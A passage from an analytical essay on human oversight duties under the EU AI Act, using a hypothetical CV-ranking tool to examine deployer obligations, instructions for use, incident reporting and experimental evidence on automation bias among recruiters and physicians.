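Under the second reading, a software firm writes part of its customers' legal duties. This helps enforcement, because an inspector can establish fairly easily whether anyone read the weekly sample, whereas a recruiter's "necessary competence" is open to dispute. But demanding instructions make a product more expensive to use, so a firm that competes for customers has a reason to require little of them. The 2021 worry about undemanding manuals therefore remains in part. An employer whose manual requires little has only light duties under Article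 26(1), and the main protection left on the employer's side is the requirement in Article 26(2) to choose suitable people.

The Commission could clarify all this in guidelines, though they would not be binding. According to the European Office of Cyprus' *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*, the Commission planned to develop guidelines in 2026 on the obligations of providers and deployers. In May, the Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) still described them as future work.

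### The fundamental rights impact assessment

Some deployers must write down how they will carry out the provider's oversight measures, as part of the fundamental rights impact assessment that Article 27 requires before a system's first use. This requirement applies to public bodies and private companies that provide public services when they use an Annex III system, except in critical infrastructure. It also applies to any deployer that uses AI to assess people's creditworthiness or certain insurance risks.

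The duty to carry out an assessment under Article 27 depends mainly on who the deployer is. An ordinary private employer therefore does not need one for the ranking tool, but a city council that hires with the same tool does. *Regulating AI Agents* lists employment management systems among the uses that Article 27 does not cover, which is true for most private companies but too broad as a general rule.

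The assessment has six elements, including the categories of people likely to be affected, the specific risks of harm to them, and the arrangements for complaints. The element on oversight, Article 27(1)(e), requires the deployer to describe how it implements the oversight measures in the provider's instructions. This further supports the view that deployers have to implement those measures, because a council can't describe implementing a measure it has left out. But Article 27 requires only a description. The council could write that two trained recruiters review every ranking and read a weekly sample, without having to show that they find mistakes.

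The description still has some practical value. The council must send the results to the market surveillance authority, which can then compare the council's account of its arrangements with what happens in practice. If the council later cuts its recruiters from two to one, it must update the account. One weakness is that, in similar cases, a deployer may rely on an earlier assessment or on one by the provider. The provider knows its tool well, but it does not know how many recruiters the council employs or what other work they have.

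The Digital Omnibus made the assessment easier to complete. Many deployers already have to carry out a data protection impact assessment under EU privacy law, and the new Article 27(4) lets them refer to it or copy parts of it where it already meets one of the obligations in Article 27. A council could not satisfy point (e) by citing a data protection assessment that only briefly mentions "human review", because that would not describe how the council implements the oversight measures. The AI Office, the European Commission's unit for AI, must also develop a template questionnaire, which may be an automated tool. Whether deployers give a proper description in the questionnaire will depend on how the AI Office words it.

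### Informing workers and applicants

Article 26(7) requires an employer to inform workers' representatives and the affected workers before it uses a high-risk system at the workplace. For the ranking tool, the affected workers include employees who apply for an internal post. Whether the two recruiters count is less clear, because the duty is to tell workers that they will be "subject to" the system, and the recruiters operate it. They would have a good argument that they count if the employer also used the tool's records to check how fast they work or how often they disagree with the ranking.

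The paragraph gives workers information but no veto. Article 2(11) allows national law and collective agreements to give workers more protection when their employers use AI. For example, a works council that learns about the ranking tool could try to negotiate a daily limit on applications per recruiter. Article 26(2) contains no such limit, so for some recruiters such an agreement may be the only firm rule on workload.

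Article 26(11) protects external applicants, even though they are not workers of the company. It requires the deployer of an Annex III system that makes decisions about people, or assists in making them, to inform those people that they are subject to its use. An employer must therefore tell applicants about the system even if a recruiter makes the final decision. A sentence in the job advertisement might be enough, and the employer doesn't have to say who oversees the system or whether anyone will open their application. Still, an applicant who knows about the system can at least ask a recruiter to take another look, and has a reason to use the separate right to an explanation in Article 86.

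### AI literacy

The literacy duty in Article 4, which already applies, covers all AI systems, not just high-risk ones. Before the Omnibus softened it, providers and deployers had to ensure, "to their best extent", a sufficient level of AI literacy among their staff. According to recital 8 of the Omnibus, a strict duty did not suit every kind of company and added to the compliance burden, particularly for smaller ones.

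Companies still have to consider what their staff already know, where they will use the system and on whom. The duty extends to others who operate a system on the company's behalf, so an employer that outsources the screening to an agency must also consider the agency's recruiters. The Commission must publish practical examples of how to comply.

Article 4 no longer demands a particular level of literacy from anyone, but that leniency does not extend to the training of overseers. The new wording limits only "this obligation", meaning the one in Article 4, and the Omnibus left Article 26(2) as it was. Article 4 concerns a workforce's general understanding of AI, so an employer can offer a reasonable course and accept that some people will learn little from it. Article 26(2) requires the particular people who oversee a high-risk system to actually have the necessary competence and training.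 Once the high-risk rules apply, an employer that sends both recruiters on the same course and then assigns oversight to the one who learned nothing could comply with Article 4 and still breach Article 26(2).

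## How information passes between provider and deployer

An employer can train its recruiters on the ranking tool only if it knows what the score measures and where the tool performs poorly. At first, only the software firm knows this. Once the recruiters start using the tool, the employer learns things the firm cannot easily see, such as how many applications each recruiter reviews in a day and why they rarely change the ranking. The Act requires the firm to share its knowledge in the instructions for use, but requires the employer to give the firm much less information.

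### What the instructions must contain

Article 13(2) requires instructions that are "concise, complete, correct and clear" and that deployers can understand. The minimum contents, in the European Commission's *Article 13*, are:

- the provider's identity and contact details;
- the system's purpose, capabilities and limits, including its tested accuracy, known risks, performance for particular groups and help with interpreting the output;
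- any changes that the provider had already planned at the initial conformity assessment;
- the human oversight measures, including technical features that help deployers interpret the output;
- the necessary hardware, the system's expected lifetime, and its maintenance and updates;
- where relevant, how deployers can collect, store and interpret the logs.

The entry on oversight measures, point (d), matters most to the recruiters, but the Act does not specify how detailed it must be. The entries below and their figures are hypothetical.

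| Subject | Vague entry | Usable entry | What the vague entry prevents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak groups | Accuracy may vary between groups. | The tool often ranks people with career breaks of over two years too low. Read their applications in full. | The recruiter cannot tell which low-ranked applications to open. |
| Meaning of the score | Higher scores indicate a better fit. | The score measures how closely a CV matches the job description. Ignore differences of under five points. | The recruiter cannot tell a real gap from a near-tie. |
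| Time for a check | Allow sufficient time for review. | In our tests, recruiters needed six minutes to check one application. | The recruiter cannot show a manager that the daily quota is too high. |
| Stopping | Discontinue use if problems arise. | Stop using the ranking if more than one in 20 low-ranked applications in the weekly sample deserved an interview. | The recruiter has no agreed point at which to stop. |

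The instructions are hardly complete if the firm leaves out test results that would help recruiters, even though every vague entry in the table could be true. A cautious lawyer might prefer the vague entries because they commit the firm to very little.

The Act supports some of the usable entries better than others. Point (b) expressly covers performance for particular groups "when appropriate" and information for interpreting the output "where applicable". Both conditions seem easy to meet for a tool that scores people. The list does not mention how long a check takes or the conditions for stopping. Point (e) requires the firm to state what computing resources its tool needs, but no point expressly requires it to state how much human work the tool needs. The description of an oversight measure is arguably incomplete without this figure, because an employer cannot otherwise tell whether it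 needs one recruiter or five. This reading of "complete" is sensible, but an authority might not adopt it.

The firm writes the first version of these instructions before any customer has used the tool, so it cannot recommend a staffing level. It can still state how long each check takes, and the employer can then calculate the total time. At six minutes each, 300 applications take 30 hours. The firm's figure may be too low if its test recruiters were rested and uninterrupted, and it will only find this out if customers report back.

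Even good instructions may not reach the recruiters. Article 13 requires the instructions to be comprehensible to the deployer, which in a large company could mean the purchasing or legal department. The employer has to pass the content on, most obviously through the training that Article 26(2) requires.

### Monitoring and logs

Article 26(5) requires deployers to monitor the system "on the basis of the instructions for use", so vague instructions weaken monitoring too. For example, the instructions for a hiring system might give a figure at which the employer should stop using it, which the employer can check every week. If they mention only "problems", recruiters have to decide what counts as one, and a manager may disagree.

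Article 26(6) also requires the employer to keep the tool's automatically generated logs for a period that suits the tool's purpose, and for at least six months, unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. The duty covers only logs under the employer's control. If the tool runs on the software firm's servers, the employer may hold few logs and would be wise to secure access to the rest in the contract.

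Keeping logs for six months may not be enough to detect discrimination, because a pattern may only emerge over several rounds of hiring. In May 2026, CEN, the European standards body, sent its members a draft standard on logging for comment. The draft, *AI trustworthiness framework*, is stricter for irreversible harm and requires logs to be kept until someone can identify the harm and attribute it.

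However, the logs may contain little about the recruiters. The draft defines traceability as the ability to reconstruct how the system was functioning, so that a provider or authority can verify that it stayed within its intended purpose. The only heading on people involved in review is in the part on remote biometric identification. But the draft's definition of an event includes an expected change that does not occur, so a firm could log that a recruiter had approved 200 rankings in a row without opening an application.

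*EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, Sharma's opinion piece for a privacy professionals' association, draws on readiness assessments at about a dozen organisations. Many had record-keeping policies but often could not prove that these covered their AI systems or that anyone knew how to retrieve the logs. When Sharma asked for an escalation path or a threshold for suspending a system, participants often fell silent. They had assumed that the vendor's documents would cover their own processes.

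This is one consultant's impression, given without figures and before the duties apply. It concerns the deployers' records, not the vendors' manuals, so it cannot show whether real instructions are closer to the vague entries in the table or the usable ones.

### When the employer must suspend or report

The employer must suspend the tool and alert others once it has reason to think that using the tool as instructed may result in the tool "presenting a risk". According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 79*, this phrase comes from EU product law and means potential harm beyond what is reasonable and acceptable given the product's purpose and normal use. For AI systems, the harm must be to health, safety or fundamental rights. A consistent tendency to rank women lower would probably meet this test, while a few poor rankings would not.

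The words "in accordance with the instructions" do not clearly require a deployer to tell anyone about a risk that results from using a tool contrary to its instructions. An employer would be in this position if the manual told recruiters to read every low-ranked application and they did not have time to do so.

A *serious incident* triggers faster reporting. The term covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, and infringements of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights. Most incidents involving hiring tools will be of the last kind. The employer must immediately inform the software firm, then any importer or distributor and the authority. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) interprets "immediately" as within 24 hours. If the firm does not answer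 within 24 hours, the employer takes over the firm's reporting duties.

The European Commission's draft guidance on serious AI incidents would limit reports of fundamental rights infringements to significant interference with these rights on a large scale, although the Act does not require such an infringement to be "serious". One of the draft's examples is a recruitment system that excludes candidates by ethnicity or gender. If the system instead wrongly ranked one applicant last and the recruiter never opened the application, this would probably not be a reportable incident under the draft, even if the rejection was unlawful. These details may change, since the Commission invited comments on the draft until 7 November 2025 (*Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025).

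The draft also excludes incidents due to "unexpected errors by the system-users". A software firm should not be able to use this exclusion whenever a recruiter fails to catch the tool's mistake, because Article 14 names automation bias and the firm should therefore expect some recruiters to trust a bad score. The draft's examples of indirect harm include a tool that discards highly qualified candidates because of their gender or ethnicity, after which the employer considers only those who passed, so the employer's reliance on the tool does not break the causal link.

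### What the provider must do with the information

The European Commission's *Article 73* requires the provider to report a serious incident to the authority in the country where it happened within 15 days of learning of it. The limit is 10 days if someone died, and two days if the incident disrupted critical infrastructure or was a "widespread infringement", which broadly means one that harms people's collective interests across several member states.

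After reporting, the firm must investigate the incident, assess the risk and take corrective action. If the investigation involves altering the tool in a way that could obscure the causes, the firm must inform the authorities first. The European Commission's draft lists software updates and modified log files among these changes, so the firm should not patch a biased ranking unannounced before anyone else can examine it.

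Article 20 of the Act requires a provider that has reason to think its system does not conform to the Act to correct, withdraw, disable or recall it immediately, even if there has been no serious incident. The provider must also inform distributors and, where applicable, deployers. If the system presents a risk, the provider must investigate the causes with the deployer that reported it.

For example, an employer might report that its recruiters cannot find applications that the tool has filtered out. Because they cannot reverse those results, the tool arguably fails Article 14, and the provider has to correct it for all its customers, which could protect applicants elsewhere. But if the tool works properly and the employer has given its recruiters too many applications to review, the product may have no defect to correct, and other employers need not hear about the problem.

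*Article 72*, as published by the European Commission, requires the provider's post-market monitoring system to "actively and systematically collect, document and analyse" data on the AI system's performance throughout its lifetime, so the provider cannot simply wait for complaints. The data must allow the provider to evaluate whether the AI system still meets the Act's requirements, including Article 14. A firm that tracks only the accuracy of its scores would collect too little, because accuracy figures cannot show whether recruiters can oversee the tool.

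Articles 72 and 73 probably have no practical effect on the ranking tool before December 2027, because they concern high-risk systems and the rules that classify a hiring tool as high-risk do not apply until then. The two articles are outside the sections that the Digital Omnibus postponed, and the Act's general start date was 2 August 2026 under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 113*.

### The rule for financial institutions

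Some banks and insurers can satisfy the monitoring duty in Article 26(5) by following the internal governance rules in EU financial services law. They keep the logs with the records that this law already requires. The monitoring rule applies to these deployers whatever the system does, so it seems to cover a bank that uses the ranking tool to hire cashiers. The bank may be able to follow its governance rules without checking how often its recruiters disagree with a ranking. Since the monitoring rule mentions only "the monitoring obligation", the better reading is that the bank must still suspend use of a risky tool and report serious incidents.

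The concession for providers is narrower. Article 72(4) lets financial institutions build post-market monitoring into their existing systems only for uses under point 5 of Annex III, which includes credit scoring, and only if the protection is equivalent. For providers already subject to equivalent reporting rules, Article 73(9) limits reporting under the Act to infringements of fundamental rights. One example in the European Commission's draft is a credit model that uses postcodes and systematically rejects people from mainly minority neighbourhoods.

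### Failures that may never reach the provider

Suppose two recruiters at a large employer handle 30,000 applications in three months, about 250 each per working day, and change the tool's ranking four times. Nobody has found large-scale discrimination, and the employer sees no reason to think the tool presents a risk. The employer probably does not have to tell the software firm anything, even though the recruiters can hardly be reviewing the applications properly.

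The provisions on routine feedback are too loose to prevent this. Article 26(5) requires deployers to inform providers "where relevant", in accordance with Article 72, which refers to data that "may be provided by deployers". Neither article specifies what a deployer must send or how often. One can argue for a broad reading, because the definition of post-market monitoring in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter IX* covers "experience gained from the use of AI systems", which includes overrides and workloads. But the definition describes what providers do, so it gives a provider good reason to ask for those figures without clearly obliging the deployer to supply them.

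An employer may refuse to share its override figures because they could help a rejected applicant challenge the decision and because they reveal how its recruiters work. A provider that hosts the tool can count overrides itself, but four changes in 30,000 could mean that the ranking is excellent or that nobody is checking it. To tell which, the provider needs to know about the quota and how managers react when a recruiter disagrees with the ranking.

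The firm could ask for this in the instructions, for example by requesting a quarterly report on overrides, time per application and reasons for skipped checks. Deployers must monitor the system on the basis of the instructions, so they would have a stronger reason to comply with such a request than to answer an optional customer survey. But competition for customers gives the firm a reason to leave the request out, as it does with other demanding instructions.

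The European Commission's template for post-market monitoring plans could encourage providers to ask employers for figures on overrides and workload by including fields for them. But the template is for the provider's plan, and employers would still have no clear duty to supply the figures. The original Act required a template and a list of the plan's elements by 2 February 2026, in a binding implementing act. The Digital Omnibus replaced this with guidance that includes a template, due by 2 September 2027, three months before the high-risk rules apply to hiring tools.

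## What experiments show about people who oversee AI

If recruiters change an AI system's ranking four times in 30,000 applications, their employer cannot tell from that figure whether they are checking the ranking. Experiments can test whether people check AI recommendations, because the researchers know which recommendations are wrong. They often plant the errors themselves and then compare people who receive bad advice with people who receive good advice or none.

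In 2022, Ben Green reviewed policies on human oversight of government algorithms and concluded that they took people's ability to provide that oversight for granted. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) quotes his warning that such policies "create a loophole that allows agencies to adopt flawed algorithms". Later experiments support Green's doubt, since people regularly follow wrong advice that they are free to reject. But people with AI help also tend to do better than people without it.

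### Whether people catch errors

*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) reports the experiment closest to the ranking tool. In it, 528 people screened résumés for 16 occupations, from housekeeper to nurse practitioner. In each round, they had four minutes to read a job description and five résumés and pick three candidates to interview. The researchers matched the work histories closely for quality and signalled each candidate's race through names and club memberships. Without AI, or with even-handed recommendations, participants chose White and non-White candidates at equal rates. When the simulated AI favoured one group, participants favoured it too, up to 90% of the time.

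Participants lost little in candidate quality by following the AI, and each saw only two biased rounds, so they had hardly any chance to notice a pattern. The experiment therefore leaves open whether recruiters would detect the bias over several months, but it shows how easily a biased tool can decide between equally good applicants, when a recruiter has least reason to object. In the most extreme condition, the AI recommended candidates from only one group, and participants still followed about 90% of its recommendations. The University of Washington (2025) takes this to mean that any awareness of the bias was too weak to cancel it out.

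The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran a similar test with professionals. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany. Each chose 12 times between two applicants for a job or a loan. The applicants were real people who had earlier added up numbers against the clock or decided how much of a loan to repay. The professionals earned money based on how one of the applicants they chose had done.

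About a third of the professionals worked without AI. Another third saw recommendations from a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality. The rest used a "generic" model that took both into account and favoured men strongly and Germans somewhat. The researchers told the generic model's users that relying on it might lead them to discriminate, and the screen showed pluses and minuses beside each applicant's gender. They still followed its recommendations as readily as the other group followed the fair model's. Professionals working alone had favoured women. This preference disappeared among those using the fair model and turned into discrimination against women among those using the generic one. The fair model did not remove bias by nationality.

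All users of the generic model had received the warning, so it may have had some effect, but it was not enough to prevent discrimination. This suggests that a provider cannot rely on an on-screen banner alone to address automation bias.

The professionals also often rejected the models' advice. Even when a model graded one applicant well above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, although always following either model would have earned most of them significantly more. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe them as averse to algorithms. This is compatible with the discrimination result, because a small influence on each decision can change the overall outcome if it is always in the same direction. A high override rate is therefore poor evidence of good oversight, since these professionals often went against the generic model and their choices still reflected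 its bias towards men.

The overseers also followed the generic model more often when its preferences matched their own. Gaudeul and colleagues cite a similar finding from public administration, a 2023 study by Selten and colleagues in which street-level bureaucrats (officials who deal directly with the public) trusted AI recommendations that confirmed their professional judgement. Such overseers will catch errors that look wrong to them but miss those that agree with their prejudices.

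In medicine, researchers can score each diagnosis against a known answer. In the summer of 2025, the trial *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* gave 44 physicians in Pakistan 75 minutes to work through six cases. They could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers had deliberately put errors in three of the six recommendations. These physicians scored 73.3% on average, against 84.9% for those who received error-free advice. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. The loss on the three affected cases was probably larger, since the average includes three cases with sound advice. According to NEJM Clinician, the cases were fictitious and about 70% of participants consulted the AI. The trial had no group without AI, so it cannot show whether the physicians would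 have done better by ignoring the recommendations.

Wang and colleagues (2023) had 40 clinicians look for ruptured knee ligaments on scans, and automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI help. Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, cites this as an example of Article 14's clause on automation bias failing. But the figure is only a share of the errors made with AI, so it doesn't show whether AI made the clinicians worse. Suppose clinicians make 20 errors alone and 11 with AI, five of them because they followed bad advice. Automation bias then causes 45% of the errors, even though the AI has almost halved the total.

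The measured rate of automation bias also depends on how researchers define it. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compares people at the US Military Academy with the general public on an identification task. Participants first answered by themselves and then saw a recommendation. The study counted automation bias only when someone abandoned their own answer for a wrong recommendation, and found it in less than 10% of the cases it examined in both samples. This definition leaves out errors of omission, in which people overlook a problem because the system did not flag it. In hiring, for example, a recruiter might never open the file of a good applicant whom the system ranked near the bottom.

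### What the provider can change

Explanations have had little effect on average in experiments, though they are an obvious feature for a provider to add. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Neither explanations nor displays of the AI's confidence significantly affected how well people and AI performed together. The analysis measured overall performance, so explanations could have reduced over-reliance in some experiments and increased it in others without changing the average.

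*Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises earlier experiments in which explanations increased over-reliance, and others in which they reduced it because checking the AI's answer was easier than doing the task alone. A recruiter can quickly check an explanation such as "four years as a ward nurse" against a CV, but "strong leadership potential" is harder to check and may just make the score more persuasive. A general account of how the algorithm works also seems to be of little use. In an experiment reported in The Parliament Magazine, people who received one still did not learn to disregard poor recommendations.

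The format of the AI's advice also matters. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 radiologists in the United States 20 cases each. A control group worked without AI, and the others received GPT-4's advice in one of three formats.

| What radiologists saw | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' accuracy compared with no AI | How often radiologists gave GPT-4's wrong diagnosis |
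|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis, with little or no explanation | 75% | +5.0 points (not significant) | 25–31% |
| Five diagnoses in order of likelihood | 65% (first choice) | +2.5 points (not significant) | 63–80% |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 80% | +12.2 points | 30% |

The ranked list did the most harm when GPT-4 was wrong. This is surprising because physicians are trained to consider several diagnoses so that they don't settle on one too early. A list of diagnoses differs from a list of applicants, but the result gives providers a reason not to assume that showing alternatives encourages people to weigh them.

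Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps physicians identify and correct the model's errors. Their figures on wrong diagnoses offer little support for this, because radiologists who saw the reasoning adopted wrong answers about as often as those who saw only a diagnosis. Part of the gain may have come from GPT-4 itself, which was right slightly more often when it wrote out its reasoning. The reasoning brought no significant advantage in cases where the model was equally right or wrong in every format, although this comparison also excluded cases in which the AI's help made the most difference. A separate analysis that controlled for the model's correctness still favoured the reasoning format. Seeing the reasoning may well have helped physicians, but it's less clear that it helped them catch mistakes.

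A warning about a particular case has worked better than a general one. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a trial with 72 physicians trained in AI. Each evaluated six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and the advice for three of the cases contained planted errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, along with an accuracy rating and a traffic light for each recommendation. They scored 7.6 points higher than the others.

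The trial did not test the benchmark figure and the traffic light separately, so either could have produced the gain. The light showed the average rating from three other language models rather than ChatGPT's own confidence, which may explain why it helped when the confidence displays in the older experiments generally did not. Other models may detect errors planted by a researcher more easily than mistakes they would have made themselves. A hiring firm that copied the idea would need to check that its lights turn red for the errors its own tool makes.

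Providers also decide how much work it takes to disagree with the AI. In an experiment with 2,784 people who checked AI-suggested labels, participants corrected fewer wrong suggestions when a correction took extra effort, as did those with a more favourable attitude towards AI, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). If a recruitment screen lets users accept a ranking with one click but requires a written reason for every change, they will probably make fewer changes, including justified ones. Written reasons may still be useful for later review, so a provider could require one whether the user accepts or changes the ranking, or ask only for a short one.

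Another option is to have people decide before they see the AI's answer, which *Trusting the Tool* lists among the measures that have reduced over-reliance. In hiring, recruiters would then have to read every application, which employers buy ranking tools to avoid. The firm could limit the measure to a random sample or to applicants near the cut-off. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* describes Liu and colleagues' meta-analysis of 52 healthcare studies, which found that clinicians did better when they considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment than when one simply handed over to the other. Recruiters who see only the applications the tool has selected are in the second situation, because the tool has handed over to them.

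### What the deployer can change

Training is the easiest measure for employers to buy. The 44 physicians in Pakistan had all completed 20 hours of training, including practice in critically evaluating AI output, and bad advice still lowered their scores. The trial had no untrained group for comparison, so the training may have helped, perhaps a lot. The result shows only that a course of this length doesn't make people immune to bad advice, and few recruiters will get one that long.

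Some of the difficulty may be that people don't notice when AI misleads them. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* reports on 185 medical students who ranked possible diagnoses before and after using AI. Accuracy improved for 65 of them and worsened for 26. Both groups rated the AI as more influential than the remaining students did, so they knew it had changed their minds but apparently could not tell whether for the better. An employer should therefore not put much weight on what its recruiters say about whether a tool misleads them. Telling recruiters afterwards which of their decisions were wrong might help more, and professionals in the Joint Research Centre's follow-up interviews complained that they lacked this kind of feedback.

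Wilson and colleagues tried a different kind of preparation in their hiring experiment. Some participants took an implicit association test before screening résumés, and others took it afterwards. The test uses reaction times to measure how strongly a person associates, for example, race with social status. Those who took it first were 13% more likely to select candidates who did not fit the usual stereotypes for the job. This is encouraging for a short exercise, but the candidates were about equally qualified, so the result does not show that people became better at recognising bad advice.

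Experience only partly protects doctors from being misled by wrong AI advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The two groups were almost equally accurate when the advice was good, so an employer who looked only at those results would not have seen how much more the inexperienced radiologists depended on the system.

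In the hiring experiment, by contrast, previous experience with hiring or AI made no difference to how people responded to the recommendations. One plausible reason is that an experienced radiologist can see something on the image that contradicts the AI, whereas closely matched résumés contain little that would show an experienced recruiter the AI is wrong. If so, experience helps only when the evidence can reveal the AI's error. An employer should not expect a senior recruiter appointed as overseer to spot discrimination between equally qualified applicants by reading one file at a time.

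There is less experimental evidence on time pressure and accountability, which employers control almost entirely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that automation bias appears to vary with accountability, but does not give the size of the effect. The hiring experiment gave participants four minutes per round, or at most 48 seconds per résumé. It did not test longer limits, so we can't tell how many participants would have resisted the AI if they had had time to read properly. Recruiters who handle 250 applications in an eight-hour day have just under two minutes for each, so the experiment's time limit was tight but not absurd.

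Instructions from the employer may matter too. After the Joint Research Centre's experiment, 13 participants took part in interviews and workshops. They put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. They also asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI. These are the opinions of a few volunteers, but they suggest that telling recruiters to "use their judgement" leaves them unsure what the employer wants. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends such guidance, continuous monitoring of outcomes, and data that let decision-makers see their own possible biases.

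### When oversight helps and when people override good advice

Vaccaro and colleagues found that people working with AI outperformed people working alone, with a medium to large standardised effect of 0.64. On average, though, the combination did slightly worse than the better of the two alone. The results varied widely, and much depended on whether the people or the AI performed better alone. The combination outperformed both when people were better, but fell short of the AI alone when the AI was better.

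In one experiment, people working with an AI were more accurate than the AI alone at one task but less accurate at another. In identifying birds from photographs, the AI was right 73% of the time, people 81%, and people with the AI 90%. In detecting fake hotel reviews, the AI was also right 73% of the time, but people were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with its help. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust themselves. The people judging hotel reviews gained 14 percentage points from the AI, but they overruled it often enough to lose some of its accuracy.

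Physicians can also underuse good advice. In a randomised trial by Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, 50 physicians diagnosed up to six cases each. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports median scores of 76% with a language model and 74% without, which is not a significant difference. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians who worked without it, so those who had access to it missed most of the improvement it could have given them.

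This problem is likely to grow as AI improves. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) reports on an essay in the medical journal JAMA arguing that people who step in to correct a consistently superior AI will probably make its results worse. The essay cites experts' distrust of algorithms and the loss of skills that people no longer practise. It acknowledges that most of the evidence comes from simulated cases, and two of its authors have business interests in medical AI. Its argument about accuracy still fits the meta-analysis well.

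This evidence is less convincing as an argument against oversight under the AI Act, because Article 14 is aimed at risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, which average accuracy measures poorly. An overseer who wrongly changes five harmless recommendations and stops one discriminatory rejection may have served the law's purpose, but an experiment that measures only accuracy would count this as a failure. The Joint Research Centre's experiment is more relevant because it measured discrimination directly, and its result was also unfavourable to oversight.

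The best results come from using people's independent judgement. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes an analysis of more than 40,000 diagnoses by people and AI models on over 2,100 realistic cases. Combined human and AI diagnoses were more accurate than either alone, because people and models make different kinds of error, which tend to cancel out. This supports Baum and Laux's suggestion that the ranking tool could collect a recruiter's rating before showing its own. But a recruiter who starts from the tool's score and adjusts it is not judging independently, so the employer cannot assume the same benefit.

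Other results are encouraging. In a randomised study by Guido and colleagues, also described in *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment*, teams of people and AI screened cancer patients for clinical trials as accurately as people reading the charts by hand, and in much less time. The Parliament Magazine mentions child welfare experts in the UK who corrected wrong algorithmic advice. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 140 studies, found that most of them reported benefits from combining people and AI, usually in short-term task performance and seldom in patient outcomes.

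### How far the results apply to high-risk systems

Many of the experiments in the meta-analysis relied on students or online workers, but the recent trials with physicians and the Joint Research Centre's study recruited people who do such work for a living. Their tasks were still short, at six to 20 cases or 12 pairs of applicants, so the results may not apply to long-term use. A recruiter who has used the same tool every day for a year may have learned its weaknesses or stopped looking for them. The stakes were also low, since no patient's treatment depended on the physicians' answers and the applicants in the Joint Research Centre's experiment stood to gain only a small payment, not a real job or loan. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that most randomised studies of language models in diagnosis have used written cases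 or structured tasks.

Errors were also much more frequent than buyers would accept in a product. The recommendations were wrong in half of the cases for physicians who received planted errors, and in 12 of the last 40 mammograms. Real overseers could easily do worse than the participants, because a person who meets one serious error in 500 cases has little reason to stay alert. High error rates help researchers, who would otherwise need thousands of decisions to observe a few mistakes, but they make the experiments better for comparing two screens than for predicting how many errors recruiters will miss.

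The AI has also changed since these experiments. The Joint Research Centre used a simple statistical model trained on 528 people, and Spitzer and colleagues used GPT-4, which newer models have long surpassed. Newer systems make fewer mistakes, but the remaining ones may be harder to see and come with more fluent explanations. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls it plausible that fluent language increases automation bias, but found no study that tested this directly. Researchers probably need to repeat the experiments on explanations first, because a modern system can answer a recruiter's follow-up questions, while most of the older experiments offered only a fixed text or a set of weights.

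No experiment has yet examined a system that had to comply with Article 14. Existing experiments can still show that having the information and power to prevent harm is not always enough for an overseer to do so. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, bankers and recruiters had a warning and an explanation of each recommendation, and were free to reject it, but the generic model still led them to discriminate against women. They lacked other things the Act calls for, such as training on the system, so the experiment does not prove that a fully compliant system would have the same result.

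The experiments also do not provide a pass mark. An authority could not reasonably treat the 55% from one study or the 90% from another as the normal rate at which recruiters follow a tool, because the two studies used different people, candidates and incentives. The same limit applies to a provider that relies on favourable results. The traffic light's success with physicians is a good reason to try something similar on a hiring screen, but it is not evidence that recruiters would notice when the hiring tool is wrong.

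## How time, authority and incentives shape oversight at work

In the experiments, researchers decided how many cases each person saw, and participants could reject the AI's advice without a manager asking why. At work, the employer sets these conditions and decides what recruiters may look at besides the score. The software firm can recommend limits in its instructions, but only the employer can hire a third recruiter to share the work.

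*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) lists the work environment, time, resources and clear responsibilities among the organisational conditions for effective oversight. There is less evidence from real workplaces than from laboratories. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026), a three-month action research study, names only two notable exceptions to the usual short experiments: a year-long study of AI in radiation oncology and interviews with developers who oversee software agents. It also cites research in which automation condensed and intensified people's work, contrary to expectations that it would lighten the load. One likely reason is that a tool takes over the easy cases and leaves people with hard ones, without a break between them.

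### An invented example with 50 wrong rejections

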